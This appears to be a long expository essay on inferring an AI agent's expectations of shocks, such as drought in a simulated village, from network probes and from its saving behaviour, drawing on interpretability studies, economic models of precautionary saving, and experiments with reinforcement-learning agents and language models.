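To test interventions, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. Interventions on the agent's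 own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. Interventions on the box routes succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

The random vectors did surprisingly well, but their success varied between vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Evidently, some arbitrary disturbances also push the agent onto the long path. Another experiment makes it less likely that the probe's vectors just damage the network. The agent normally fails all of 200 further levels with a corridor that it must not block, but adding the vector for stepping into the corridor enabled it to solve some of them.

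### Other vehicles on the road

A Sokoban box moves only when the agent pushes it. Other traffic is a better stand-in for the weather, because a driver doesn't decide where other cars go, although they may react to the driver. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed simulated drivers for their own future positions and those of nearby vehicles. One driver had learned by imitating recorded human driving (behaviour cloning) and another by reinforcement learning. The probes predicted which of 64 squares around the agent's car a vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later.

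For the behaviour-cloning driver, the probes reached an F1 score above 50% for its own position and below 10% for other vehicles. Random guessing among 64 squares would score less than 2%, so the network carries a little information about other vehicles. Probes on the raw input are a fairer baseline than guessing, because the input already includes the speed of nearby cars. The table shows how many percentage points of F1 the activations added over that baseline, with each driver trained on its largest set of traffic scenes.

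| Driver | Own car, 1 second | Own car, 4 seconds | Other vehicles, 1 second | Other vehicles, 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 17.0 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 27.7 | 5.6 | −0.8 |

The reinforcement-learning driver's activations were no better than the raw input for predicting other vehicles four seconds ahead. Yet the driver reached its destination 99% of the time and hit another vehicle in about 2% of cases. The activations of a version trained on 100 scenes had beaten the raw input by 5.7 points at four seconds, so further training seems to have removed information that the driver did not need. A village agent's network might likewise lose information about the winter as training continues.

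Jeon and colleagues also examined the moments before collisions. In the behaviour-cloning driver, the probe's signal for the area close to the car became clearly stronger only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement-learning driver showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer crashes to analyse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the drivers detect critical vehicles too late. But collisions are a biased sample, because they exclude every case in which a driver detected the danger early and braked in time. Studying only droughts that hit an empty store would create a similar bias. A better analysis would compare all the dangerous situations, including those that ended well.

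Jeon and colleagues changed the network's representation of where another vehicle was going, then decoded the driver's own plan from a later layer. For instance, they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the driver's path and checked whether the decoded plan turned away. The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for behaviour cloning and in 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning, which suggests that predictions about others feed into the plan. However, this evidence is weaker than the Sokoban result, because they judged success by the decoded plan and not by the car's path, whereas the Sokoban agent had to carry out the new plan.

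### A plan is not an expectation of a shock

A probe that predicts how much grain the village agent will store next season decodes the agent's plan but doesn't reveal why the agent stores grain. To find an expectation of a shock, the researcher must choose a label that the agent's actions can't affect, such as whether the next harvest will be a drought harvest. Whether the village will go hungry is an unsuitable label, because a probe could predict hunger just from the agent's plan to store nothing.

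Even a probe trained on the right label may detect the agent's plan instead of its expectation. If the agent stores 40 units after a dry winter and 20 after a wet one, its planned storage predicts drought, and the probe may rely on that alone. The designer can separate the two by giving the agent another reason to store, such as an occasional festival that will need 20 extra units. The researcher fits the probe in years without festivals, then compares a dry winter without a festival to a wet winter with one. The agent plans to store 40 units in both cases. A probe that relies on the plan will give the same drought probability for both, while one that relies on information about the weather will give about 30% after the dry winter and 10% after the wet one.

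Neither the Sokoban study nor the driving study measures an expectation of a shock in this sense. The Sokoban targets all depend on the agent's own moves. The driving probes target events largely outside the agent's control, but no designer set a hazard for those events, so there is no true probability to compare with the activations.

### Why the value estimate is not enough

Many reinforcement-learning agents, including the Sokoban agent, compute a value estimate, which is a prediction of the total reward to come. This estimate should fall when the outlook gets worse, but it combines the probability of each event with how good or bad the event is, so it does not by itself measure how likely the agent thinks an event is.

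Suppose the reward is the size of the harvest, and a village harvests 100 units in a normal season and 20 in a drought. With a 10% risk of drought, the expected harvest is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 units. An accurate value estimate would be the same for a village that never has a drought and harvests 92 units every season. It would also be the same for a village with a 20% risk of a milder drought that leaves 60 units.

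Changing the reward doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is the square root of the harvest, so that losses reduce it more when grain is short, the village with a 10% drought risk has an expected reward of about 9.45 per season. A certain harvest of about 89 units gives the same reward. That is a different matching harvest from before, but the value estimate is still the same whether the village faces a risk of drought or a certain, slightly smaller harvest.

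A successor representation keeps the events separate. For each type of event, it holds the expected number of future occurrences, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor determines how much less. If it is 0.9 and the drought probability is 0.1 every season, the expected count from next season onwards is

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

In the village with a certain harvest of 92, the count is zero. The two villages still have the same value because the value estimate holds only the total weighted harvest. Future seasons have a total weight of 10. In the risky village, normal seasons have a weight of 9 and droughts a weight of 1, so the total is 9 × 100 + 1 × 20 = 920 units, the same as 10 × 92 in the other village.

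A researcher can look for such counts even in an agent that wasn't built around them. The researcher can label each recorded set of activations with the discounted number of droughts that followed it, then fit a probe to predict this number from the activations. If the hazard is constant, multiplying the predicted count by 0.1 gives the probability of a drought in each season.

However, the count gives little information about timing. A drought that is certain next season and never happens again also has a count of 1. When the hazard depends on the winter, this year's weather barely changes the count, because later seasons make up most of it. Suppose dry and wet winters are equally common, and the hazard is 30% after a dry winter and 10% after a wet one. The count is then 2.1 after a dry winter and 1.9 after a wet one. For the coming harvest, a probe that predicts drought next season is more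 useful.

### Beliefs about what an agent cannot see

Earlier probing studies examined what agents represent about the hidden parts of their present surroundings. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo and Azar (2018) trained networks to predict an agent's future observations, then tested whether the activations revealed facts such as the agent's position in a three-dimensional maze. They wanted to find a belief state, which summarises everything that past observations imply about the current situation. The activations encoded both the hidden facts and the uncertainty about them. In visually complex worlds, one family of training methods produced accurate beliefs only when it predicted several steps ahead and took the agent's actions into account.

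*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020) used a more elaborate probe, a decoder that answered English questions from the internal states of agents trained in a three-dimensional world of coloured objects. Training the decoder did not alter the agents, so the answers had to come from information the agents already held. The agents encoded facts about objects, their properties and their positions.

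Training in both studies directly rewarded prediction, so the studies don't show that an agent trained only to feed a village would develop the same beliefs. The beliefs are also about the present state of the world, though they can still matter for forecasts. If the village climate switched between dry and wet decades and the agent wasn't told which it was in, its belief about the current decade would imply a probability of drought next season.

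### Whether capable agents must have a world model

If every capable agent had to learn the probabilities of its world, a probe's failure to find them would be a reason to look harder. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of this type in *General agents contain world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probabilities that the world will move from one state to another, given the agent's action. In the village, these would include the chance of drought.

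Their proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a researcher could tell a village agent that follows instructions to either pull the left lever and then see at most k droughts in 20 seasons, or pull the right lever and then see more than k. The agent can't influence the weather, so its best choice is the lever that goes with the more likely outcome. With a hazard of 10% per season, the chance of at most one drought is 39% and the chance of at most two is 68%. A competent agent therefore pulls the right lever when k is 1 and the left lever when k is 2. The researcher can estimate from this switch at 2 out of 20 that the hazard is about 10%, just by watching which lever the agent pulls.

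Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes an error bound. Let P be the true probability, n the longest sequence of subgoals that the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The recovered probability differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 101 and no failures, the error is at most 4.2 percentage points for a drought risk of 10% and at most 1.4 points for a risk of 1%. The second bound is larger than the risk itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still treat a 1% disaster as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such low-probability transitions, and these include many of the shocks that matter most.

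The theorem also relies on assumptions that many simulated worlds break. The world must have finitely many states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a world where a village can starve permanently. The transition probabilities must stay fixed over time, although a hazard can depend on the winter if the winter is part of the state. The agent must also observe the whole state and choose its actions without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirements of full observation and non-random actions. For agents that act partly at random, the new proof requires a failure rate below one half, and the recovered probabilities are less accurate.

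The more serious limitation is that the theorem requires a general agent, one that can succeed at many goals such as the lever choices. The usual village agent has a single task, keeping people fed, and a fixed storage rule may be enough for that. Richens and colleagues also show that an observer can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from even a perfect agent's choices if its goals reach only one step ahead. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that an observer can work out the probabilities from the agent's choices across many goals, but not that a linear probe will find them in any particular layer.

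### Information that the network does not use

A probe can also decode information that the agent does not use for the decision being studied. Suppose a dry winter also means less firewood, and the agent manages both firewood and grain. Its network may represent the dry winter only because that helps it manage firewood. A drought probe would then work well, even though the dry winter had no effect on how much grain the agent stored.

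*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives a clear example of this gap in language models. Models from three families completed rhyming couplets. At the line break after the first line, the word that will complete the rhyme is on average eight tokens (words or parts of words) away. Linear probes at the line break could often predict this word, and in the largest model of each family they predicted it much better there than at the start of the second line.

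As a negative control, Ma and Rui fitted similar probes to ordinary text. These predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is, so the success with couplets is specific to rhyming and not a general ability of probes to predict later text. The equivalent control for the village is a world where droughts are unrelated to the winter or anything else the agent observes. If a drought probe beats the constant forecast on unseen runs of that world, the method has an error.

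Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the completions to the other rhyme. It had almost no effect in every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, even where the probes had worked well. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in the larger models of all three families. Most models evidently took the rhyme from that word and made little use of the copy at the line break.

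An intervention can also mislead. If the village agent's network represents the winter weather in two places, editing one may leave the grain store unchanged because the network uses the other. The researcher would have shown that the network doesn't use the edited copy, but the agent could still be storing grain because it expects a drought.

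## How saving reveals expectations, and what it leaves undetermined

Researchers can use economists' models of household saving to estimate, from the amount of grain an agent stores, how likely the agent thinks a drought is. The estimate depends heavily on the preferences they assume the agent has.

### Saving for an expected decline

According to the permanent income hypothesis, people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, so they save when they expect their income to fall. Campbell (1987), in *Does Saving Anticipate Declining Labor Income?*, derived a test from this idea. If the theory is right, saving should predict falls in labour income at least as well as any forecast that uses public information. In the theory's strictest form, saving this period is

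s = −[E(Δy₁)/(1 + r) + E(Δy₂)/(1 + r)² + E(Δy₃)/(1 + r)³ + …]

Here Δy₁ is the change in labour income between this period and the next, Δy₂ is the change in the period after that, r is the interest rate and E is the agent's expectation. The minus sign means that an expected decline in income, which is a negative change, adds to saving.

Suppose the village can lend and borrow grain at 1% per season, and the chance of drought is always 20%, so the average harvest is 84 units. After a normal harvest of 100, the agent expects a drop of 16 next season and no further change on average, so it saves 16/1.01, or 15.8 units. With a 10% chance of drought, it would save 7.9 units. A researcher who trusted the equation could calculate the expected drop from either amount.

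The equation holds exactly only if the agent in effect lives forever, discounts the future at the interest rate and has quadratic utility. Utility, u(c), is the value to the agent of consuming c units, and marginal utility, u′(c), is the value of one more unit. With quadratic utility, marginal utility falls in a straight line as consumption rises, so a 10% chance of losing 80 units raises expected marginal utility exactly as much as a certain loss of 8. Such an agent responds to its average expected income and ignores the risk around it.

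In the working-paper version, Campbell (1986) tested the equation on American data from 1953 to 1984 by comparing saving with a statistical forecast of declines in labour income. When the forecast used one quarter of past data, its correlation with saving was 0.995 for one measure of saving and 0.96 for another. When it used five quarters, the correlations were only 0.45 and −0.48. Campbell thought the one-quarter forecast matched saving so closely probably in part because it used so little information. The average level of saving fitted badly in every case. Because labour income was growing, the equation implied that people should borrow heavily against future earnings, but they saved far too much for that. Still, higher saving tended to precede weaker growth in labour income, so changes in saving apparently contained some information about expectations even though the level was misleading.

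Campbell and Mankiw instead describe the aggregate data with only half of consumers looking ahead, while the other half follow a rule of thumb of consuming their current income. A village agent that followed this rule would store nothing even if it was sure of a drought, and the equation would wrongly imply that the agent expected no decline in income.

### Saving because income is uncertain

The quadratic agent is risk averse, since it would give up some grain to avoid the risk of drought, but it doesn't store any extra because of that risk. Kimball (1990), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, introduced a way to measure the tendency to save more in response to risk. In the 1989 working paper, Kimball calls this tendency prudence, the propensity to "prepare and forearm oneself" against uncertainty, as opposed to the wish to avoid it. An agent is prudent if its marginal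 utility rises faster and faster as consumption falls, which means that the third derivative of utility is positive. The measure of prudence is −u‴/u″, which is zero for quadratic utility and 2/c for logarithmic utility.

A village with just two seasons shows the difference. The agent has 100 units of grain, stores s of them and feeds the village the other 100 − s. Stored grain earns no interest, and the agent cares equally about both seasons. The next harvest brings in 100 units, or 20 with probability p. The best amount to store is the one at which another unit is worth as much next season as it is now:

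u′(100 − s) = (1 − p) u′(100 + s) + p u′(20 + s)

If p is 10%, the expected harvest is 92. An agent with quadratic utility stores 4 units, as it would if it were certain to harvest 92, because this gives the village an average of 96 units in each season. An agent with logarithmic utility stores 11.3 units. The extra 7.3 units are precautionary saving.

Kimball also estimates that a small risk raises saving about as much as a certain loss equal to prudence times half the variance of income. In the village, that loss would be 2/96 × 288, or 6 units, and spreading it over two seasons would add 3 units to the store. The correct figure is more than twice as high because a drought is a large, one-sided risk. Solving the full equation is therefore safer for shocks like this.

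The buffer-stock model describes consumers who are both impatient and prudent. In Carroll (1992), they would borrow against their future income if it were certain, but because it isn't, they fear running out of assets. Under plausible conditions, they aim for a target level of wealth. They save when they are below the target, because their fear outweighs their impatience, and spend some of their wealth when they are above it. Such a target doesn't always exist. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) derives conditions on impatience that guarantee one.

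A target makes saving harder to interpret, because an agent that has reached it adds nothing to its store. An agent in the two-season village can also stop adding to its store, but because the story ends after the second season, not because the agent is impatient. Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility, expects drought with a probability of 10% and already has 20 units in the store. It will carry exactly 20 units forward, since 0.9/120 + 0.1/40 = 1/100. If it had 30 units, it would reduce them to 24. A researcher who looked only at additions to the store would conclude that this agent did not fear drought, so the calculation has to include what the agent already holds.

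Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2007) tested the buffer-stock model with Italian surveys that asked people how much wealth they held as a precaution. The paper treated each answer as that person's target wealth, and the results did not support the model. This could mean that people don't save towards a target, or that they can't state their target accurately.

### From an amount of saving to a probability

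In the village, the researcher observes s and wants to know p. Solving the earlier equation for p gives

p = [u′(100 − s) − u′(100 + s)] / [u′(20 + s) − u′(100 + s)]

The numerator is how much more a unit is worth to the agent now than after a normal harvest, which is what the agent gives up by storing that unit. The denominator is how much more a unit is worth after a drought than after a normal harvest. The ratio is the saving-implied expectation.

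Suppose the agent stores 11.3 units. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so

p = (1/88.7 − 1/111.3) / (1/31.3 − 1/111.3) = 0.0023/0.0230,

or about 10%. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1, meaning that a 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about 1%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, marginal utility is 1/c² and the same 11.3 units imply a probability of about 5%. This agent minds a hungry season more, so a smaller risk is enough to make it store that much.

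| Assumed utility | Drought probability implied by storing 11.3 units |
|---|---|
| Quadratic | 28% |
| Logarithmic (relative risk aversion of 1) | 10% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 5% |
| Relative risk aversion of 3 | 2% |

Different pairs of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour, which is called the identification problem. Watching a thousand identical seasons wouldn't distinguish the four agents in the table, because each would store 11.3 units every time.

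Saving does rule out some explanations. An agent certain of a drought would store 40 units, whatever its risk aversion, to have 60 in each season. If an agent with an empty store stores 60 of its 100 units, no probability of drought can explain the choice in this model, so the agent must have some other reason.

### Other explanations for the same store

Patience also affects how much an agent stores. The calculation assumed that the agent cares equally about both seasons. If it gives the next season 10% less weight, then with logarithmic utility, storing 11.3 units implies a drought probability of 15% instead of 10%. An agent that gave the next season 25% more weight would store 11.3 units even if it expected no drought.

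Loss aversion, a stronger dislike of losses than liking for gains of the same size, also affects saving, though economists disagree about the direction. *Precautionary Savings, Loss Aversion, and Risk* (Dhami, Hajimoladarvish and Georgalos, 2023) studies a two-period problem much like the village's, with a certain income now and either a good or a bad one later. In its model, cutting consumption today is a certain loss, while the loss that saving would soften occurs only in the bad state, so loss aversion reduces saving. Several earlier models left out the loss today and predicted that loss aversion increases saving.

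Dhami and colleagues tested their prediction on 79 students, using choices between lotteries to estimate each student's loss aversion. Loss-averse students were less likely to save as a precaution, as predicted. Only 46% of all saving choices fitted the precautionary motive, and in 36% the students saved too little even to keep their expected consumption level.

Suppose the agent in the village has logarithmic utility and regards 100 units as normal, and each unit below that lowers its utility by an extra tenth of what a unit is worth at that level. If it stores 11.3 units, it must expect a drought with a probability of about 14%. A researcher who overlooked its loss aversion would conclude that it is more optimistic than it is.

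An agent may also save because its own preferences could change. In *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (Ma, Song and Toda, 2026), agents save more if there is any chance that they will be less risk averse next period. At a consumption of 100 units, marginal utility is 1/100 with a relative risk aversion of 1 but 1/10,000 with a relative risk aversion of 2. An agent that might move from 2 to 1 therefore has a strong reason to save grain, because extra grain would be worth more to it after the change. The gap widens as consumption grows, so this motive persists at any level of wealth, whereas precautionary saving fades. Ma and colleagues show that a very rich agent of this type would save almost all of any additional wealth, which an observer could easily mistake for fear of a catastrophe.

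Finally, the agent may like having grain. If each stored unit gives it a little under a quarter of the satisfaction it would get from an extra unit of food when eating 100 units, an agent with logarithmic utility will store 11.3 units even when it is certain that no drought will come. An agent trained with a small reward for the size of its store would do the same.

The size of the store can also reflect what the agent used to expect. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) simulates households that don't know how long expansions and recessions tend to last. At first, they think the economy may switch often, so they consume 12.4% or 17.2% less than fully informed households, depending on their initial beliefs. As they learn the truth, they become less cautious, but they keep much of their accumulated wealth and continue to save more. Similarly,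 an agent that feared drought ten seasons ago may have a large store today. The designer can control for this by giving every copy of the agent the same store just before the decision.

### Changing the hazard, storage costs and insurance prices

Since one amount of saving fits many explanations, the researcher has to change something about the village and see how the agent responds. The most direct change is to the hazard. Suppose the chance of drought is 10% after a wet winter and 20% after a dry one. An agent that knows this and has logarithmic utility will store 11.3 units after a wet winter and 17.6 after a dry one. An agent that just likes grain, or always stores a fixed share of the harvest, will store the same amount both times. A difference is therefore good evidence that the agent's view of the coming season affects its saving.

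However, a response doesn't reveal the probabilities an agent believes. An agent with a relative risk aversion of 2 that believed the chances were 5% and 12% would also store 11.3 and 17.6 units. The strength of the response also depends on preferences. Dhami and colleagues gave their students a future income that could rise or fall by equal amounts with equal probability. When they raised the size of the possible change from 500 to 2,000 units, loss-averse students increased their saving by 302 units more than the others did. An agent that doesn't respond may not have seen enough droughts to learn what a dry winter means.

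Changing the share of stored grain that rots provides information about preferences. Two agents that look identical when no grain rots are easy to tell apart when a fifth of it rots before the next season. The logarithmic agent, which expects drought with a probability of 10%, cuts its storage from 11.3 units to 4.0. The agent with a relative risk aversion of 2, which expects drought with a probability of 5%, cuts its storage only to 8.8, because it needs grain in a drought more urgently and will accept a worse return.

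This works much less well for patience. An agent with logarithmic utility that gives the next season 10% less weight and expects drought with a probability of 15% also stores 11.3 units when no grain rots. When a fifth rots, it stores 4.9, close to the patient agent's 4.0. A few units of noise in the agent's decisions would hide the difference. The method also relies on assumptions about the shape of the utility function between the observed points, and it fails if the agent doesn't understand that stored grain rots. A reinforcement-learning agent that had never seen grain rot during training might go on storing as before.

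Insurance avoids several of these difficulties. Suppose the store is closed, and the agent can buy x units of cover at a price of q per unit. It pays the price after the next harvest whatever happens and receives one unit of grain per unit of cover in a drought. The village then has 100 − qx units after a normal harvest and 20 + (1 − q)x after a drought. The agent's best choice of x satisfies

p(1 − q) u′(20 + (1 − q)x) = (1 − p)q u′(100 − qx)

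If q equals p, the two marginal utilities are multiplied by the same factor, so they must be equal. A risk-averse agent whose utility doesn't depend on the state of the world then consumes the same amount in both states, which takes 80 units of cover. It buys less cover at a higher price and, if the contract allows, more at a lower one. The price at which the agent insures fully therefore equals its own probability of drought, and the researcher finds this price by offering cover at several prices.

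The result doesn't depend on how risk averse the agent is. If the agent expects drought with a probability of 10% and the price is also 10%, it buys 80 units with either logarithmic utility or a relative risk aversion of 2. At a price of 15%, the amount does vary with risk aversion, and the agent buys 45 units in the first case and 61 in the second. Patience doesn't affect the result because the payment and the payout fall in the same season, and a liking for stored grain doesn't affect it because the contract doesn't involve the store.

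The main weakness is the condition that utility doesn't depend on the state. A drought may also make the villagers ill, so that each unit of grain is worth twice as much to them as after a normal harvest. An agent that expects a 10% chance of drought would then insure fully at a price of about 18%, and the researcher would overestimate its expectation. Loss aversion can also make full cover the best choice over a range of prices, so the researcher can only narrow the probability to a range. If the agent gives rare events more weight in its decisions than their probability warrants, as people often do, the price reflects that weight rather than the probability.

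Offering insurance can also distort the measurement. An agent may reasonably take an expensive contract as a sign that droughts are common. A language model may buy full cover at any price because insurance sounds responsible, although comparing several prices would reveal this. A reinforcement-learning agent can't use a contract it has never encountered, and training it to do so may change the expectation the researcher wanted to measure. One option is to include the contract in training from the start, with prices set at random so that they carry no information about the hazard.

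A researcher can also measure the agent's preferences separately, for example by offering it gambles with known odds. These measure risk aversion, but *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* shows that the strength of the precautionary motive also depends on how willing an agent is to shift consumption between periods, even with its attitude to risk held fixed. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the designer of the simulated world already knows the reward and discount factor, but can infer the agent's preferences from these only if training has taught it to maximise that reward.

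### Whether people save as the model predicts

Even when the agent's preferences are known, the calculation assumes that it saves the optimal amount. Duffy and Orland, in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*, tested this assumption in a laboratory where they controlled both the risk and the payoffs. Their 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, played a series of three-period lives, receiving a random income in each period. In the first two periods, they decided how much to consume and how much to save or borrow, and in the third they consumed whatever was left. There was no interest. Consuming c units paid 0.77 × ln(c) dollars, which effectively gave every student logarithmic utility.

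Income averaged 70 units throughout. It ranged from 35 to 105 for 100 of the students, and the other 50 students had incomes from 60 to 80. Each student played 15 lives in which borrowing was possible in the second period and 15 in which it wasn't. The buffer-stock model predicts that people will save more when income varies more, and that they will save more in the first period if they know they can't borrow in the second.

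As predicted, students with the wider range of incomes saved more in the first period, by about 7 units, whether or not they could borrow later. Average income was the same in both groups, so the extra saving is precautionary saving of the type Kimball's theory describes. Contrary to the prediction about borrowing, students who knew they wouldn't be able to borrow saved slightly less in the first period, by 1.7 units with the wider range of incomes and 2.0 with the narrower one. Neither difference was statistically significant. Duffy and Orland had calculated in advance that they would need far more students to detect the predicted effect reliably, so the result is weak evidence against the model.

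The students also saved too much. In the second period, average saving exceeded the optimum in every version of the experiment, in one case fivefold. Duffy and Orland attribute much of this to an aversion to debt. Students saved in 69% to 85% of the cases where saving was the best choice, but borrowed in only 52% to 63% of the cases where borrowing was. They knew the range their future income came from, but differed from the model in their dislike of borrowing, which the assumed utility function left out. A researcher who applied the inversion to these students would mistake that dislike for pessimism about their future income.

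Individual decisions were much noisier than the averages. In the first period, the typical gap (root-mean-square error) between a student's saving and the model's prediction was 16 to 23 units, depending on the version of the game, compared with an average income of 70. Students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking came closer to the optimum. Practice over 15 lives reduced errors by 13% to 26%. Simulated agents can practice far more, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would use the practice any better.

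Despite these errors, the students' first-period decisions earned between 95% and 99% of the best possible payoff, so they had little reason to be more precise. The same problem arises in the village. For an agent with logarithmic utility that expects drought with a probability of 10%, storing 16.3 units instead of 11.3 lowers expected utility by as much as losing 0.2% of its consumption in both seasons. Training on reward would barely correct this mistake, even though the mistake raises the drought probability implied by the agent's saving from 10% to 18%.

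## What the saving of AI agents has shown

A researcher who assumes an agent's expectations can also estimate its preferences from its saving. The researcher can state such assumptions explicitly in a small, controlled problem, but it is harder to say what the agents wanted or expected in a larger simulated world.

### A learner that has no probabilities

*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) simulated households that decide every quarter how much to spend and save. Each quarter, an employed household has a 6% chance of losing its job, and an unemployed household has a 39% chance of finding one. Unemployment cuts income by a little over half. The households have logarithmic utility and can't borrow.

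Kaplowitz compared a reinforcement learner with a rational agent that has these probabilities and calculates the best plan. The learner is given how much it values consumption, but not the probabilities. Instead, it uses a small neural network to estimate the value of each level of savings, given whether the household has a job. The network starts with the rational agent's estimates. After every quarter, the learner compares its estimate with the outcome and adjusts the network slightly. Losing a job leaves the household worse off than the network estimated, so the estimate falls.

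In one experiment, Kaplowitz gave one copy of the learner four quarters of unemployment and another copy four quarters of work. Afterwards, the copy that had worked spent more than the rational agent at every level of wealth, while the copy that had been unemployed spent less when its wealth was low. In a larger simulation of 50 households over 50 quarters, households with more past unemployment spent less than others with the same wealth and income, but the effect was small. A household that had always been unemployed would spend less than one that had never been unemployed, by about 4% of an employed household's quarterly income.

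The learner has no estimate of the risk of losing a job, so a researcher who knew its utility function and calculated its saving-implied expectation would wrongly conclude that unemployment had made it more pessimistic about jobs. Kaplowitz acknowledges that researchers can't extract clear beliefs about future unemployment from this kind of agent.

How the learner spends extra money helps to reveal the mistake. Kaplowitz also calculated the best plan for a pessimistic agent that multiplies the true probabilities of losing a job and of staying unemployed by 1.5 and rescales them. The pessimist spends less than the rational agent and also spends a smaller share of any extra money. After unemployment, the learner spends less but tends to spend a larger share of extra money.

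This difference comes from how the network learns. Losing a job lowers the estimated value most at the household's current level of savings and less at higher levels. The next few units of savings then seem very valuable, so the household saves more. Savings beyond that seem to add little, so it spends much of a windfall. Eight quarters into the simulation, unemployed learners that had started in the poorer half would spend 50% of a large transfer, while those that had started in the richer half would spend 34%. Kaplowitz measured this by freezing each learner and comparing its choices with and without the transfer.

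A researcher who sees an agent's spending at several levels of wealth can therefore rule out simple pessimism in a case like this. The result might not hold for agents with much more experience. In one long run, the learner drifted from the rational plan at first but had mostly returned to it after 240 quarters. The learners also spent more on average than the rational agent over the first 50 quarters, so the same calculation would make the typical learner look like an optimist.

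### Saving when income is certain

Hao and Xie (2025), in *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, gave five language models from 2024 a saving problem without risk. Each model played a middle-aged worker in urban China who divides lifetime spending between a working period and a retirement period. The prompt presented the worker's savings, income in both periods and the interest rate as certain. One version of the prompt also specified a utility function with a relative risk aversion of 2. In that version, the worker has about 1.1 million units available in the working period, and the best plan is to spend about 726,000 of them and save the rest.

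Each model answered 16 times. DeepSeek-V3 came within 5% of the optimum in 91% of its choices, GPT-4o in 56% and Llama-3.1-405B in 4%. Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often produced plans that left money unspent at the end of retirement. These were mistakes in solving the problem, because the prompt contained no risk and the utility function gave no reason to leave money unspent. Someone who saw only how little these workers spent might mistake the errors for fear of the future.

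The village designer could use the same idea as a control. Before estimating how strongly an agent expects a drought, the designer can tell a copy of the agent that every harvest will bring in 100 units. If the copy still stores 10 units, then an agent that stores about the same amount in the real village has given only weak evidence that it expects a drought.

Hao and Xie also ran a version without the utility function and told the models to follow their "gut feeling". The models left even more money unspent. Of the 80 answers, 12 gave a precautionary reason for saving, such as health problems in retirement, although the prompt mentioned no such danger. Half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers cited rising prices, and three questioned the interest rate or raised the possibility of a scam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited Chinese habits of saving in 13 of its 16 answers, which probably reflects the role more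 than any expectation. One Llama answer gave uncertainty as a reason to spend, saying that life is short.

These explanations may not be what determined the amounts, but they suggest that a language model's expectations can include risks that the world's designer left out. A designer who sets the hazard to zero therefore can't assume that the agent expects it to be zero.

In a further experiment, Hao and Xie varied the tax on interest income and compared the models' saving with the predictions of the standard theory. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the theory predicted that saving would hardly change as the tax rose. A value of 0.5 fit the models' cuts in saving better. This estimate assumes that the models treated their future income as certain. It is also little guide to how they would prepare for a drought, because in a problem without risk, relative risk aversion measures only how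 willing an agent is to move spending from one period to another.

### Preferences fitted to financial advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulate people whose future income, employment and investment returns are uncertain. They asked about 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing. The simulated people follow GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. For each simulated person and year, the software picks a prompt by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaces any figures with the simulated person's own, and sends it to GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Mini turns the advice into dollar amounts. The simulation then draws the person's income, employment and investment returns for the next year.

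Choukhmane and colleagues looked for the preferences that would lead a rational person to accumulate wealth and hold shares as the AI agents did. This person knows the true risks of losing a job and of poor investment returns, which the model bases on American data. The best fit was a relative risk aversion of 5.3, which is within the usual range, and an annual discount factor of 1.034, which is unusually high. A factor above 1 means that the person values utility next year more than utility this year. At 1.034, utility 30 years from now counts 2.7 times as much as utility today.

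Choukhmane and colleagues consider such patience unrealistic. They suggest that GPT-5.2 may set ambitious saving targets because people tend to fall short of them. Another possible explanation is that it overstates the risks. If it gave advice as though job loss were twice as likely as it really is, it would recommend more saving. The estimation assumes that beliefs are correct, so it would have to attribute the extra saving to patience or risk aversion. This is the identification problem again, except that here beliefs are assumed instead of preferences.

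The estimates hardly depend on the language model, but they do depend on the prompt:

| Prompt | Model | Discount factor | Relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| Written by respondents | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 5.3 |
| Written by the researchers | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 4.7 |

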